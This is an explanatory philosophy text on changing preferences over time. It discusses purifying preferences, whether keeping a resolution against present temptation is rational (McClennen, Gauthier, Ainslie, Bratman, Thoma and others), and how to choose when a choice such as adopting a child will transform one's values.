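Suppose a patient gives death a value of 0, her present health 0.97 and a full recovery 1. An operation would cure her but has a 1% risk of killing her. She refuses it because she treats the risk as if it were 5%, which makes the operation worth only 0.95 to her. A doctor using this method would keep her values but correct the weight she gives to the risk. The operation is then worth 0.99, so he would recommend it.

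In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that economists who try to purify preferences presuppose an *inner rational agent*, a decision maker inside each person with consistent preferences that a "psychological shell" distorts before the person acts. They argued that psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent. Someone might take cake when it is at the front of a display and fruit when the fruit is at the front, without making any mistake in reasoning. Without the display's influence, there might be no preference left to discover.

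Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer if she were rational without assuming that she has a rational agent inside her. He described a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her and regrets them afterwards. He thought it uncontroversial that she wouldn't binge if she were fully rational.

Beck develops this reply by distinguishing *procedural rationality*, which depends on how a person forms her attitudes, from *structural rationality*, which depends only on whether her attitudes fit together. He defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met all the requirements of structural rationality but otherwise stayed as close as possible to what they are now. These are the preferences of an improved version of the person, and the definition does not imply that they already exist inside her.

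In Beck's version of the example, the woman intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires her to choose fruit over cake, but she intends to choose cake. Her attitudes don't fit together. She could fix this either by intending to choose fruit or by giving up her intention to stay healthy. Either way she changes one intention, so it isn't clear which change keeps her closer to her present self.

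Beck breaks the tie with the widely shared belief that good health usually makes people's lives go better. He can do this because, following Hausman and Michael McPherson, he treats preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists in. If someone's attitudes were fully consistent and she still preferred cake, he would normally take her preference as stronger evidence than the general belief about health.

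This avoids the inner rational agent, but anyone who uses Beck's tiebreaker has to take a view about what is good for people. Economists often like to measure welfare by preferences because it lets them avoid taking such a view. Beck acknowledges that his approach requires some assumptions about welfare, though he considers them minimal. He also says that economists would need a more precise account of what makes one set of attitudes closer to another.

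Purification would not necessarily help Dana. She prefers spending and would prefer to prefer saving, but these attitudes are consistent, so purification has nothing to correct unless structural rationality requires people to have the preferences they would prefer to have. If she also intended to retire at sixty and believed she had to save her bonuses to do so, her attitudes would be inconsistent, and she could resolve this either by intending to save or by giving up her plan to retire early. Her wish to be a saver would be some evidence in favour of saving, though Kara's envy of her extravagant friends shows how unreliable such evidence can be.

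## Is it rational to keep a resolution one now wants to break?

A resolution sets a past preference against a present one, whereas Dana has her two conflicting preferences at the same time. If the office worker on her coffee break resolves to watch one episode of television and stops when it ends, even though she now wants to watch another, she acts against her present preference. Philosophers who think stopping can be rational have to explain why her plan should still count when she no longer wants to carry it out.

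### Plans that every time slice prefers

McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, blames the problem on an assumption he calls *separability*. It requires the worker, at the end of the first episode, to choose as she would if she had watched nothing, made no plan, and were offered the two outcomes she can still reach, so her resolution makes no difference.

McClennen argues that separability is an assumption beyond choosing by consequences. The worker preferred one episode before the break and prefers two now, so the advice to choose the outcome she prefers doesn't settle what she should do. Only separability makes her present preference decisive. Separability also differs from being open to new information, since it requires her to drop her plan even if she has learned nothing.

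In McClennen's view, someone who accepts separability can't really cooperate with her later self. She can only predict what that self will do and adjust to it, for instance by precommitting. He considers precommitting second best because it uses up resources.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan she likes best at the start and carries it out. McClennen defends resolute choice when it leaves some of her time slices better off than sophisticated choice would, and none worse off. A sophisticated worker watches nothing, although she always prefers one episode to none, so every time slice would gain if she resolutely watched one and stopped. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen thinks this gain gives the later self an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve.

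One might object that, by the end of the first episode, the worker can no longer choose to watch nothing. She has already gained from her resolution and now only has to decide whether to keep watching. McClennen can reply that this objection assumes separability, but someone who finds separability obvious will reject resolute choice for denying it.

Pettigrew worries instead that if people always had to follow the plan that looked best at the start, someone who planned her whole life at twenty would still be bound by it at sixty. He sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. McClennen's condition avoids much of this difficulty, because the sixty-year-old may not prefer the old plan to the life she would have had without it.

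However, the same condition excludes some ordinary temptations. Suppose the first episode ends on a cliffhanger, and the worker now thinks stopping there would be worse than never having started. Her tempted time slice then ranks watching one episode below watching none, so McClennen's argument no longer applies, even though her resolution to stop seems no less sensible than before.

### Judging ways of deliberating

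Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, bases his argument on a story from David Hume. Two farmers would both do better if they helped each other harvest. The first farmer's crops ripen a week before the second's, so the second would have to help first. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the favour. If he always does what will make his life go best from then on, he won't return it. The second farmer knows this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone.

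The first farmer could get help by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he would return it. But he can't sincerely give this assurance if he knows he will later have better reason to break it. Gauthier concludes that we should judge ways of deliberating rather than single acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes a person's life go best, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who thinks he has reason to keep his word can get help that a farmer who considers each act separately can't.

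Gauthier thinks a person should keep an assurance only when keeping it will leave her better off than if she had never given it. Suppose she offers $100 for an object that is worth at least that much to her, then realises that the seller would have accepted $50. She should still pay the $100, because she does better than if she had made no offer. But if she thoughtlessly promises to meet a friend when she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break the promise.

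Gauthier's test also works for resolutions. Without a resolution, the worker would have watched nothing. Even when tempted, she prefers one episode to none, so by this test she should stop after one.

The same reasoning has a stranger result in a puzzle that Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will get the money before tomorrow afternoon, and you can keep it even if you don't drink the toxin. Drinking it will then seem pointless, and if you know tonight that you won't drink it, you can't form the intention.

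Gauthier and McClennen think a rational person can form the intention and should then drink the toxin. By Gauthier's test, being ill for a day but a million dollars richer is better than never having formed the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this conclusion completely counterintuitive and count it against resolute choice.

Derek Parfit objected that a person can have good reason to make herself act irrationally. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and begs the robber to kill his children. Threatening him is now useless, so the robber leaves. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that begging was. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays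 on Gauthier's work, calls Parfit's examples of this kind convincing.

Gauthier answers that we shouldn't accept a theory on which rational deliberation defeats its own purpose if a better one is available. But he admits that his theory only reduces the problem. People's expectations change with time, and he thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on those reasons will look best from every point in a person's life.

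### Deciding a whole series at once

Temptations usually recur. Even while the worker wants a second episode today, she may want to watch only one tomorrow. In 1997 Gauthier called such preferences about similar future choices "vanishing point" preferences, and proposed that people should follow them when tempted.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie had already suggested that a person could strengthen her will by what he calls *bundling*, which means treating today's choice as settling a series of similar ones. Suppose she discounts hyperbolically, so that a reward is worth its amount divided by 1 plus the delay in days. She can have 10 units today or 18 tomorrow, and she will face the same choice again in two days.

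| | Take 10 | Wait for 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's choice | 10 | 18/2 = 9 |
| The choice in two days | 10/3 ≈ 3.3 | 18/4 = 4.5 |
| Both together | 13.3 | 13.5 |

She takes the 10 if she considers today's choice alone, but waits if she settles both choices together. The second choice is still some way off, so she judges it more patiently, and the gain she sees in waiting then is slightly larger than the loss she sees in waiting today.

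Exponential discounting never produces this switch. With a daily discount factor of δ, she compares 10 with 18δ today. Each value in the later choice is the corresponding value today multiplied by δ². For both choices together, she therefore compares

10 × (1 + δ²) with 18δ × (1 + δ²)

The same factor multiplies both sides, so whichever option has the higher discounted value today also has it over a series of any length. If δ is 0.5, for example, taking the smaller reward is worth 10 against 9 for one choice, and 12.5 against 11.25 for two.

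The beta-delta model does allow the switch. With a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, the person in the earlier example took 10 today over 15 tomorrow. If the choice recurs in two days, taking the smaller reward both times is worth 10 + 6 = 16 and waiting both times is worth 9 + 9 = 18.

An obvious objection is that our hyperbolic discounter could take the 10 today and wait in two days' time. This is worth 10 + 4.5 = 14.5 to her, more than either bundle. But in two days she will be just as tempted to make an exception, and if she makes one every time, she will never wait.

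On Ainslie's view, she can't count on making only one exception, because she will see giving in today as a precedent and expect to give in next time too. Waiting today leaves her 1 unit worse off, while waiting next time, two days from now, would gain her about 1.17 by her present reckoning. So waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that she will wait next time by at least 86 percentage points. If the same choice will come up on three later occasions, two days apart, a rise of about 33 points on each would be enough.

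The bundling account may describe well how some people resist temptation. Whether it justifies their waiting today depends on whether doing so makes them more likely to wait later, for example by giving them confidence. If a person's choice today is only evidence of what sort of person she is, a causal decision theorist would tell her to ignore that evidence when choosing. And if she knows she will wait next time whatever she does now, bundling gives her no reason to wait today.

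### Regret and reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that people can achieve complicated things, alone or with others, only if they generally stick to their plans. He therefore thinks there is some rational pressure to keep to a plan when nothing is wrong with it.

This pressure is useful even when nobody is tempted. John Broome discusses the biblical story of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son. Suppose that obeying God and saving his son are such different values that neither option is better, but they aren't equally good. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may reasonably turn back when he reaches the foot of it. But turning back then is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. If he had a general reason to stick to his plans, he would not reach this result through two choices that each seemed reasonable.

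In cases of temptation, Bratman adds that a planner should consider how she will view her choice once the plan is complete. The worker expects to regret a second episode and to be glad if she stops at one. Bratman holds that this normally counts in favour of keeping her resolution, though he allows that regret can be misguided. His condition does not support drinking Kavka's toxin, because someone who takes the million dollars and doesn't drink it will have nothing to regret.

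Expected regret doesn't always need the support of a plan. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman describe someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web. No single extra second of browsing will determine whether she finishes, but if she browses for long enough, she won't. She has to stop in time, but she doesn't need to decide in advance exactly when. This seems right for the memo, where many stopping points would do. The worker, however, has only one good stopping point, and she may miss it if she waits until the episode ends to decide.

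Holton defends keeping the resolution by arguing that it gives the worker a reason not to ask herself again whether to watch a second episode. If she does ask, her judgment may well shift, because she is now absorbed in the story. But she can remember that she resolved to stop, and even notice that she wants to continue, without reopening the question. Because she hasn't reconsidered, she can stop without judging that it would be better to go on.

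This is plausible advice for people who know that temptation distorts their thinking, but it is less help to someone who has already reconsidered. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) proposes that she should treat the conflict as a disagreement with her own past judgment. When two equally well-informed people disagree, each may have reason to doubt that she is right. Similarly, if the worker now thinks a second episode would be best but remembers reaching the opposite conclusion an hour ago with the same information, she has some reason to distrust her new judgment. Unlike Holton, the paper concludes that it can therefore be irrational to act on that judgment.

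The proposal fits changes of judgment better than changes of taste. If the worker now thinks that a second episode won't interfere with her work, her earlier view that it would is evidence that she is wrong. But if she now cares more about the story than about her work, she and her earlier self don't disagree about any fact. Similarly, someone who used to love rich meat and now hates it has no reason to doubt his present taste.

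### A standard that shifts with temptation

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, Thoma argues that McClennen and Gauthier have not shown that resisting temptation is rational. She asks what standard we should use to judge whether an action serves a person well. Rational choice theorists usually use the person's preferences among outcomes, but in temptation cases those preferences change, so the standard changes too.

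In Gauthier's argument, each farmer ranks the outcomes the same way throughout the harvest, so we can ask which way of deliberating serves him best. But the worker's ranking changes. Before the break, the best way of deliberating is one that will make her stop after one episode. At the end of the episode, she would prefer one that let her plan to watch two and then do so. If rationality requires her to deliberate in whatever way is best by her present preferences, it no longer requires her to stop.

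Vanishing point preferences don't solve this. When she is tempted, the worker prefers resisting every time to giving in every time, but she prefers giving in today and resisting on all other days to either. Gauthier could reply that people who don't make exceptions do better in life. But by the worker's present preferences, the best policy would be to make this exception and no others. To rule this out, we would have to assume that she must treat similar cases alike, and Thoma sees nothing in the worker's pursuit of her own ends that requires this.

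Gauthier supposes that a person's reasons must relate to her aim as she sees it when she acts. This counts against defending him by saying that we should judge a way of deliberating by the preferences she had when she adopted it. *Assure and Threaten* also sets aside cases where a person's values change. Gauthier later extended the argument to temptation, but by 1997 he had doubts about doing so.

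McClennen compares keeping a resolution to cooperation between people. Thoma tests the comparison with two ways of thinking about a person's time slices. On the first, they are separate agents, so the tempted worker never agreed to the resolution, because she didn't exist when her earlier self made it. She is like a farmer who comes back from a rest to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field without asking. Returning the favour might be kind, but if he doesn't care about that, his own ends give him no reason to do it.

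If the time slices are instead stages of one agent, the worker is cooperating with someone who has changed her mind. Suppose a farmer promises to help a neighbour, who then takes a dislike to him and no longer wants his help. It would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. The comparison works only if the later time slice regards the resolution as her own and still has some obligation to respect preferences she has replaced, and Thoma doesn't see how both could be true.

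McClennen might drop the comparison and say that a rational person must aim at what is better for all her time slices. But some people don't care about their past or future preferences. If the worker cared enough about hers, she would already rank stopping first.

Alternatively, one can deny that a person's preferences are the real standard. Thoma suggests that they may be a summary of deeper desires and concerns, and that the summary can be wrong. Perhaps the worker never stops caring more about her work than about the story, but loses sight of this when the episode ends. Stopping is then rational because it serves what she cares about, and we don't need McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments about ways of deliberating and cooperation between time slices. If her deeper concerns also change, the standard still shifts and their arguments fail as before.

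The worker's old preference returns quickly, which is some evidence that her deeper concerns never changed, but a brief preference isn't always a mistake. Chrisoula Andreou describes a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then asks for one during labour. Her new preference may better represent what she cares about than the old one did.

Thoma allows one exception, for cases where a person's deeper concerns permit several rankings equally well. Suppose the worker's concerns don't settle whether one episode or two would be better, so that her ranking before the break and her tempted ranking are both acceptable. If she switches rankings and foresees the switch, she will watch nothing, which is worse than one episode by either ranking. She therefore has a reason to keep the same ranking throughout, or to act as if she did. An argument like Gauthier's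 has some force in such cases, though Thoma thinks few real temptations are like this.

Thoma's critique is persuasive against anyone who defends resolutions without saying which of a person's preferences matter most. It has less force against Bratman, who thinks that plans bring rational requirements of their own. In recent work, Bratman has also moved away from the idea that people should act against their present preferences, and now suggests that there may be rational pressure to change those preferences to fit the plan.

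### Does rationality apply to one moment or to many?

Many decision theorists hold that every requirement of rationality concerns a person at a single time, a view called *time-slice rationality* that Brian Hedden defended in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). If this view is true, rationality requires the worker's attitudes to fit together before the break and again when the episode ends, but it doesn't require the later attitudes to fit the earlier ones.

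Resolutions can still matter on this view, but only through what she now wants and believes. She may now want to be someone who keeps her resolutions, which should already affect her ranking. Or she may remember that she made this one with a clear head, and take that as evidence that she is misjudging now. But if she has considered everything she cares about and still prefers a second episode, she isn't irrational to watch it.

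Andreou argues in *Choosing Well* (2023) that rationality applies to series of choices as well as to single ones. Her main example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million but in agony, and would rather be back at 0 with no money.

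His preferences form a cycle, like the stamp collector's, rather than changing as the worker's do, and each step follows his preference at the time. Andreou thinks that such preferences can be rational but that he sometimes has to act against them. In her view, people rank outcomes against one another and also put them into categories, such as "great", "good" and "terrible". Because the boundaries are vague, no single step clearly takes the man from one category to another, but the whole series does. Andreou's rule is that, unless something unexpected happens, a series of choices shouldn't leave a person in a worse category than she could have reached.

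Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, replies that we can handle such cases without the categories if we let rationality apply to a series of choices. She uses a rule from voting theory. Option A *covers* option B if the person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything they prefer B to. The rule forbids ending up with an option that another available option covers.

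We can apply this rule to the stamp collector, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays ten cents for each trade. She could finish with A, with C and ten cents less, with B and twenty cents less, or with A and thirty cents less. She prefers A to A with thirty cents less. The only outcome she ranks below A with thirty cents less is B with twenty cents less, and she ranks that below A too. So A covers A with thirty cents less, and the rule forbids her third trade. No option covers any of the other three outcomes, so she may stop at any of them. Refusing the third trade goes against her preference between the two stamps on offer, but her preferences over all four outcomes support it.

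Thoma also doubts that categories are more reliable than preferences. When someone compares two jobs, she usually considers features such as pay and hours before forming an overall view. She can make a mistake in forming that view, whether she ranks the jobs or calls one good. If she preferred a job that was worse in one respect and better in none, we would say that her preference was mistaken, not that she should take the job. Thoma concludes that the real standard is a person's attitudes to the features of her options.

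The worker's case is harder than the collector's for a rule based on preferences. The collector can apply one set of preferences to the whole series, but the worker's preferences before the break differ from those she has after the episode, and the rule doesn't determine which to use. Andreou's categories might help if the worker still thinks an afternoon with her work undone is a poor one even while she wants a second episode. But Thoma holds that when someone prefers what she considers a worse kind of outcome, at least one of her attitudes is mistaken, and we would have to look at her deeper concerns to find out which.

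### The cost to utility theory

These philosophers would change different parts of the theory of utility maximisation.

| | What a utility theorist would have to give up |
|---|---|
| McClennen | separability, and with it the usual method of solving decision trees backwards |
| Gauthier | the requirement that every act maximise utility, although ways of deliberating still should |
| Ainslie | treating each choice as a separate problem |
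| Bratman | ignoring past plans and expected regret, or, in his later work, taking present preferences as given |
| Holton | the assumption that people should compare their options afresh at every choice |
| Thoma | the assumption that a person's preferences are the final standard for her actions |
| Andreou | both that assumption and the practice of judging choices one at a time |
| Hedden | nothing, but the theorist must accept that a series of rational choices can end badly |

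Ainslie's change is the smallest, because a person who bundles her choices still maximises discounted utility over the series. Thoma's change also leaves the mathematics unchanged, since a utility function can represent the preferences the worker would have if she were not mistaken about what she cares about. But an adviser would then need a way to find out what those preferences are.

An economist who only wants to describe the worker's behaviour may not have to give up anything. A resolute worker watches one episode whenever she can stop after one, and nothing if she has to choose between none and two. Her ranking before the break fits all of these choices, whereas no single ranking fits those of a sophisticated worker. On the revealed preference reading, the resolute worker therefore never acts against her preferences. She acts against them only if preferences are states of mind, so that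 she can still want a second episode while she turns off the television.

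## How should one choose when the choice will change one's preferences for good?

The office worker's wish for a second episode soon passes, but some choices change what a person wants for the rest of her life. Ruth is deciding whether to adopt a child. She spends her free time with close friends and at an evening club she helps to run, and she prefers this to life as a parent, which would leave little time for either. But she expects that if she adopted, she would come to love the child and then prefer being a parent.

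Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from this problem, having struggled for more than a decade with the decision whether to adopt.

If Ruth were facing a temptation, she could expect to return to her present view and regret having abandoned it. But if she became a parent, she would probably never return to it. Her new preference wouldn't depend on being tired or close to a reward, and she would probably be glad to have it. She therefore can't settle the matter by asking which preference is distorted.

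Some lasting changes of taste cause no problem. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who is choosing between a fish restaurant and a steak restaurant for her birthday dinner, and who now prefers fish. Even if her taste changes before the day, she can compare the restaurants by the pleasure each would bring her. Stigler and Becker would look for a similar constant aim behind Ruth's preferences. Pettigrew doubts that we can find one, because it isn't clear what the child-free person and the parent would both be trying to get more of.

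### Whose preferences count?

Suppose we can measure how much Ruth values each life, now and later. The last column shows how much she will value her chosen life once she is living it.

| | Ruth now | Ruth later |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts | 4 | 9 |
| Doesn't adopt | 7 | 7 |

The simplest answer is that Ruth should follow her present preferences and not adopt. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2020 that this already follows from standard decision theory, under which people should maximise expected utility by the beliefs and utilities they have when they choose. Ruth can still care about satisfying her later self, but her present utilities should already reflect that, so counting the later self's preferences separately would count them twice.

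But people may also oppose their own later preferences. If a man who admires hard work learns that he will one day want to retire early and go fishing, he might save less now to stop himself from doing so. If only his present preferences count, this is sensible, even though he will have to live with the result when he is older.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives more weight to the preferences of the person who lives the life being judged. He imagines someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and if she stays single she will prefer being married. Suppose that if she married, she would value marriage at 3 and single life at 5. If she stayed single, she would value single life at 6 and marriage at 8. Bykvist holds that how she would feel about the life she doesn't lead is irrelevant, so we can ignore the 5 and the 8. That leaves 6 for single life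 and 3 for marriage, so staying single is the better choice.

On the simplest reading of this rule, Ruth should adopt, because 9 is more than 7. This reading gives no independent weight to her present objection to parenthood, which is hard to accept when a change would be repugnant. A student who despises people who care about money may expect to become one of them if she studies business. She could reasonably feel that her future self's high score gives her no reason to study business.

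Bykvist returned to the marriage case in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010). He argued that we risk inconsistency if we say both that people's desires determine what is good for them and that they must prefer what is better for them. Whichever life is better for the person in his example, she will prefer the other if she leads the better one.

### Does the past have a vote?

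When Derek Parfit was young, he most wanted to be a poet. He wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it, unlike someone who wants a rollercoaster ride next year only if she will still enjoy it. He later lost the desire, and asked whether his earlier desire still gave him a reason to write poems.

Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do for himself partly by what he wanted ten years ago. A case that Brandt attributed to Parfit and James Griffin suggests that past preferences do count. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. He won't live to change his mind again, so if his past preferences don't count, he should send for one, yet many people feel that he shouldn't.

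Pettigrew thinks this feeling comes instead from our suspicion that Bill still has his old values and is being tempted to act against them. In a variant of the story, Brenda, a lifelong atheist, is converted by seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Few of us would object to her calling a priest.

He argues that a better reason for counting past preferences is that people owe something to those who have made sacrifices for them. A woman whose late grandmother sacrificed her own interests to educate her may let her grandmother's wishes tip the balance when she decides whether to go to university. If Ruth had spent her twenties saving to afford a family one day, she could likewise give some weight to what she wanted then. This shows only that she may count her past preferences, but that is enough to refute the claim that she must ignore them.

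### Big decisions

In 2006, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices like Ruth's *big decisions*. A big decision changes a person's core beliefs and desires, and she can't undo it. She knows this when she chooses, and the option she rejected still matters to her afterwards.

Ullmann-Margalit told of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had when they became parents. Eventually he had children, became just as boring, and was happy. He had turned out as he feared, but by his new standards this wasn't bad. She doubted that ordinary rational choice could connect his old standards to his new ones, because it assumes that a chooser's standards stay the same. One could ask which preferences one would prefer to have, but these second-order preferences may change too.

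She also noticed that many people avoid making big decisions. They drift, taking one small step after another, and realise only later that they have changed their lives. Small steps can be sensible if they let someone turn back. Ruth might look after a friend's children for a few weekends, though this would tell her little about loving a child of her own.

### Can Ruth know what parenthood is worth?

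The 9 in the table rests on the assumption that Ruth can predict how much she will value being a parent. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people in her position can't. An experience is *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as with tasting a durian for the first time. It is *personally transformative* if it changes the person's core preferences. Paul calls an experience transformative if it is both, and her main example is having a first child.

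In Paul's view, people normally assess a possible future by imagining themselves living it. Ruth can't do this for parenthood because she lacks the experience she would need to imagine it. Surveys of parents don't solve the problem, because averages don't show how she in particular would respond. Paul also thinks relying on surveys would make the choice less authentic, since Ruth would be setting aside her own view of her future. If Ruth can't assign a utility to being a parent, she can't calculate the expected utility of adopting.

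Pettigrew replies that Ruth can treat her later utility as she would any other uncertainty, by assigning probabilities to what it might be, just as the bus passenger assigns probabilities to traffic. In 2016, Geißler and Laude reported that about a fifth of parents regret parenthood. Suppose Ruth takes this as a rough guide and thinks there is an 80% chance that she will value her life as a parent at 11 and a 20% chance that she will value it at 1. Her expected later utility is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 1 = 9. She would refine the probabilities by looking at people who resemble her, especially other adoptive parents.

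This reply doesn't require Ruth to know what parenthood feels like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa made a similar point in 2015 by distinguishing an experience's character from its value. A person can know that losing a leg would be bad without having lost one. Paul can still say that Ruth's decision would be inauthentic, but that standard of authenticity seems too strict. A patient who has never had an operation can ask former patients whether theirs was worth it without being alienated from her own life.

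Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli suggested in 2018 that not knowing what an experience will be like may not matter enough to block a decision. Suppose someone deciding whether to have a child gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, money 0.35, and what parenthood is like 0.25, and divides each weight between the two options. Her partner wants a child, so the full 0.4 goes to having one. Money favours neither option, so each gets 0.175. Even if the experience counts entirely against having a child, that option scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, while not having one scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425.

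Reuter and Messerli also asked people how much such considerations mattered to them. Many gave the experience too little weight for it to prevent a decision, and parents answered much like people without children. Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett objected in 2021 that people may give the experience little weight only because they find it hard to evaluate. If so, the survey is weaker evidence about how much the experience should matter, though it still shows how people decide.

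Paul proposes that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. A curious person might try durian for this reason, but curiosity is a poor reason to adopt a child. It is also unclear why this kind of choice would be authentic if one based on other parents' reports isn't, since Ruth can decide whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like without being able to imagine it.

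### Averaging the selves

Pettigrew proposes that Ruth treat her past, present and possible later selves as a group on whose behalf she is choosing. The present self decides, using a weighted average of the group's utilities but not of their beliefs. All the selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if she uses the best-informed beliefs she has now. But a later self with different values could complain if the present self considered only her own values.

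Leave the past aside, and let *w* be the weight of Ruth's present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her later self. Adopting is then worth

4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

Not adopting is worth 7 whatever the weights are, and adopting is worth 9 − 5*w*, where *w* is the weight of her present self. So she should adopt if *w* is below 0.4. For example, adopting is worth 8 if *w* is 0.2. If *w* is 0.6, adopting is worth 6, and she should keep her present life.

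The 4 must measure how Ruth now values parenthood before she takes account of her later self's values. If it already includes a bonus for that later self's happiness, the average would count that happiness twice. Ruth may find it hard to separate the two, since wanting a good future is part of how most people judge a life.

The calculation also leaves out how the later parent would value the life she gave up. Pettigrew thinks that expecting to be glad you had children, as parents often say they are, isn't enough reason to have them. Suppose you are choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and now like them equally. If you read the bleak one, you would then assign a value of 2 to having read it and 1 to having read the cheerful one. If you read the cheerful one, you would assign 8 to having read it and 5 to having read the bleak one. You would be glad of either choice, but you would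 value it at 8 after the cheerful novel and only 2 after the bleak one.

In a harder case, a woman has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and won't wish she had had a different one. Her later gladness would be a bad argument for conceiving now, and not only because of what conceiving now would mean for her. The gladness would come from her attachment to that particular child, and she would also have become attached to a child conceived later.

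### How much weight should each self have?

One might give equal weight to every year of a life. Suppose Ruth has valued parenthood at 4 for 20 years of adult life and expects to have 40 years as a parent, and that a child-free life is worth 7 to her in every year. The years with her present outlook make up a third of the total, which is below 0.4, so she should adopt. If she were older and expected only 25 years as a parent, they would make up 0.44 of the total and she shouldn't. Age is relevant to adopting, but it seems odd that a long habit of not wanting children should count against adoption in this way.

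Voorhoeve objects to measuring welfare by an average of this kind. He imagines a man who cared about art for 30 years and has cared only about banking for the past 10. The average implies that evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off, although he sees no value in them.

Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires equal weights, or much else. He suggests that people may give more weight to the selves they are more closely connected to. He takes this idea from Parfit (1973), who argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological continuity, which is a matter of degree. When the connections are weak, we may regard a later self almost as a different person.

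Pettigrew thinks that shared memories, beliefs and values connect a person's selves at different times, as do the sacrifices one self makes for another. Parfit illustrated the role of shared values with a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can cancel and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. Years later he asks her to cancel it. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit thought the wife should refuse, because the older man can't release her on the younger man's behalf.

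Weighting a later self by the values it shares with the present one can usefully limit the influence of extreme later preferences. Suppose a man can commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He now values committing at 6 and not committing at 4, but when he retires he will value committing at 4 and keeping all the money at 8. If his present self has a weight of 0.8 and his later self 0.2, committing wins by 5.6 to 4.8. If he will instead become so greedy that he values keeping the money at 20, not committing wins with the same weights, by 7.2 to 5.6. But his later values would also be further from his present ones. If this reduces his later self's weight to 0.05, committing wins again, by 5.9 to 4.8.

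The same principle makes adoption harder to justify, because the more parenthood would change Ruth, the less weight she would give to the future self who is very glad she adopted. Pettigrew leaves much of this weighting to her judgement. She can learn from his theory what the decision depends on, but she can often choose the answer by choosing the weights.

### Do the selves share a scale?

We can average Ruth's present utilities with those she would have as a parent only if both are on the same scale, just as we can average temperatures only if they are in the same unit. The lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to measure utility leave the zero and the unit open, so nothing in Ruth's choices as a parent shows that her 9 is on the same scale as her present 4. If we doubled all the parent's utilities, they would represent the same preferences, but adopting would be worth 18 to her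 and would have the higher average whenever *w* was below about 0.79. If we halved them, adopting would be worth 4.5 and could never have the higher average.

Economists face the same difficulty when they compare two people's utilities. One proposal is to score everyone's worst outcome 0 and their best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who imagined ever more horrible tortures would then raise the utility of a lemon ice cream, because it would move up his scale. John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining oneself in their position, with their tastes. Ruth would then have to judge whether it is worse to be herself now and lose her job or to be a parent whose child loses theirs, and if Paul is right, she can't yet imagine being that parent.

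Finding pairs of outcomes that differ in value by the same amount for both selves, such as chocolate and vanilla ice cream, would fix the unit but not the zero. Adding 5 to the value the parent gives every outcome leaves the differences between her outcomes unchanged, but it raises the 9 to 14, and adoption then wins if *w* is below 0.7. The zero matters because the later parent exists only if Ruth adopts.

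Pettigrew's solution is to compare a change in value over time with a difference in value at one time. Suppose Ruth now values her present life at 7, parenthood at 4 and a lonely life without work at 2. She may judge that the value she gives parenthood would rise by as much as the gap between her present life and the lonely one, which is 5. As a parent, she would then value parenthood at 4 + 5 = 9. With two suitable comparisons of this kind, she can fix both the zero and the unit. The method is less demanding than imagining a whole life from the inside, but Ruth must still predict how large the change will be.

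### Is satisfaction too cheap?

Suppose a woman lives under an oppressive government. By her present values, submitting is worth 4 and resisting is worth 7. If she submits, she will learn to approve of her rulers and will value her life at 9. These numbers are the same as in Ruth's case, so a theory that implies Ruth should adopt could also imply that this woman should submit.

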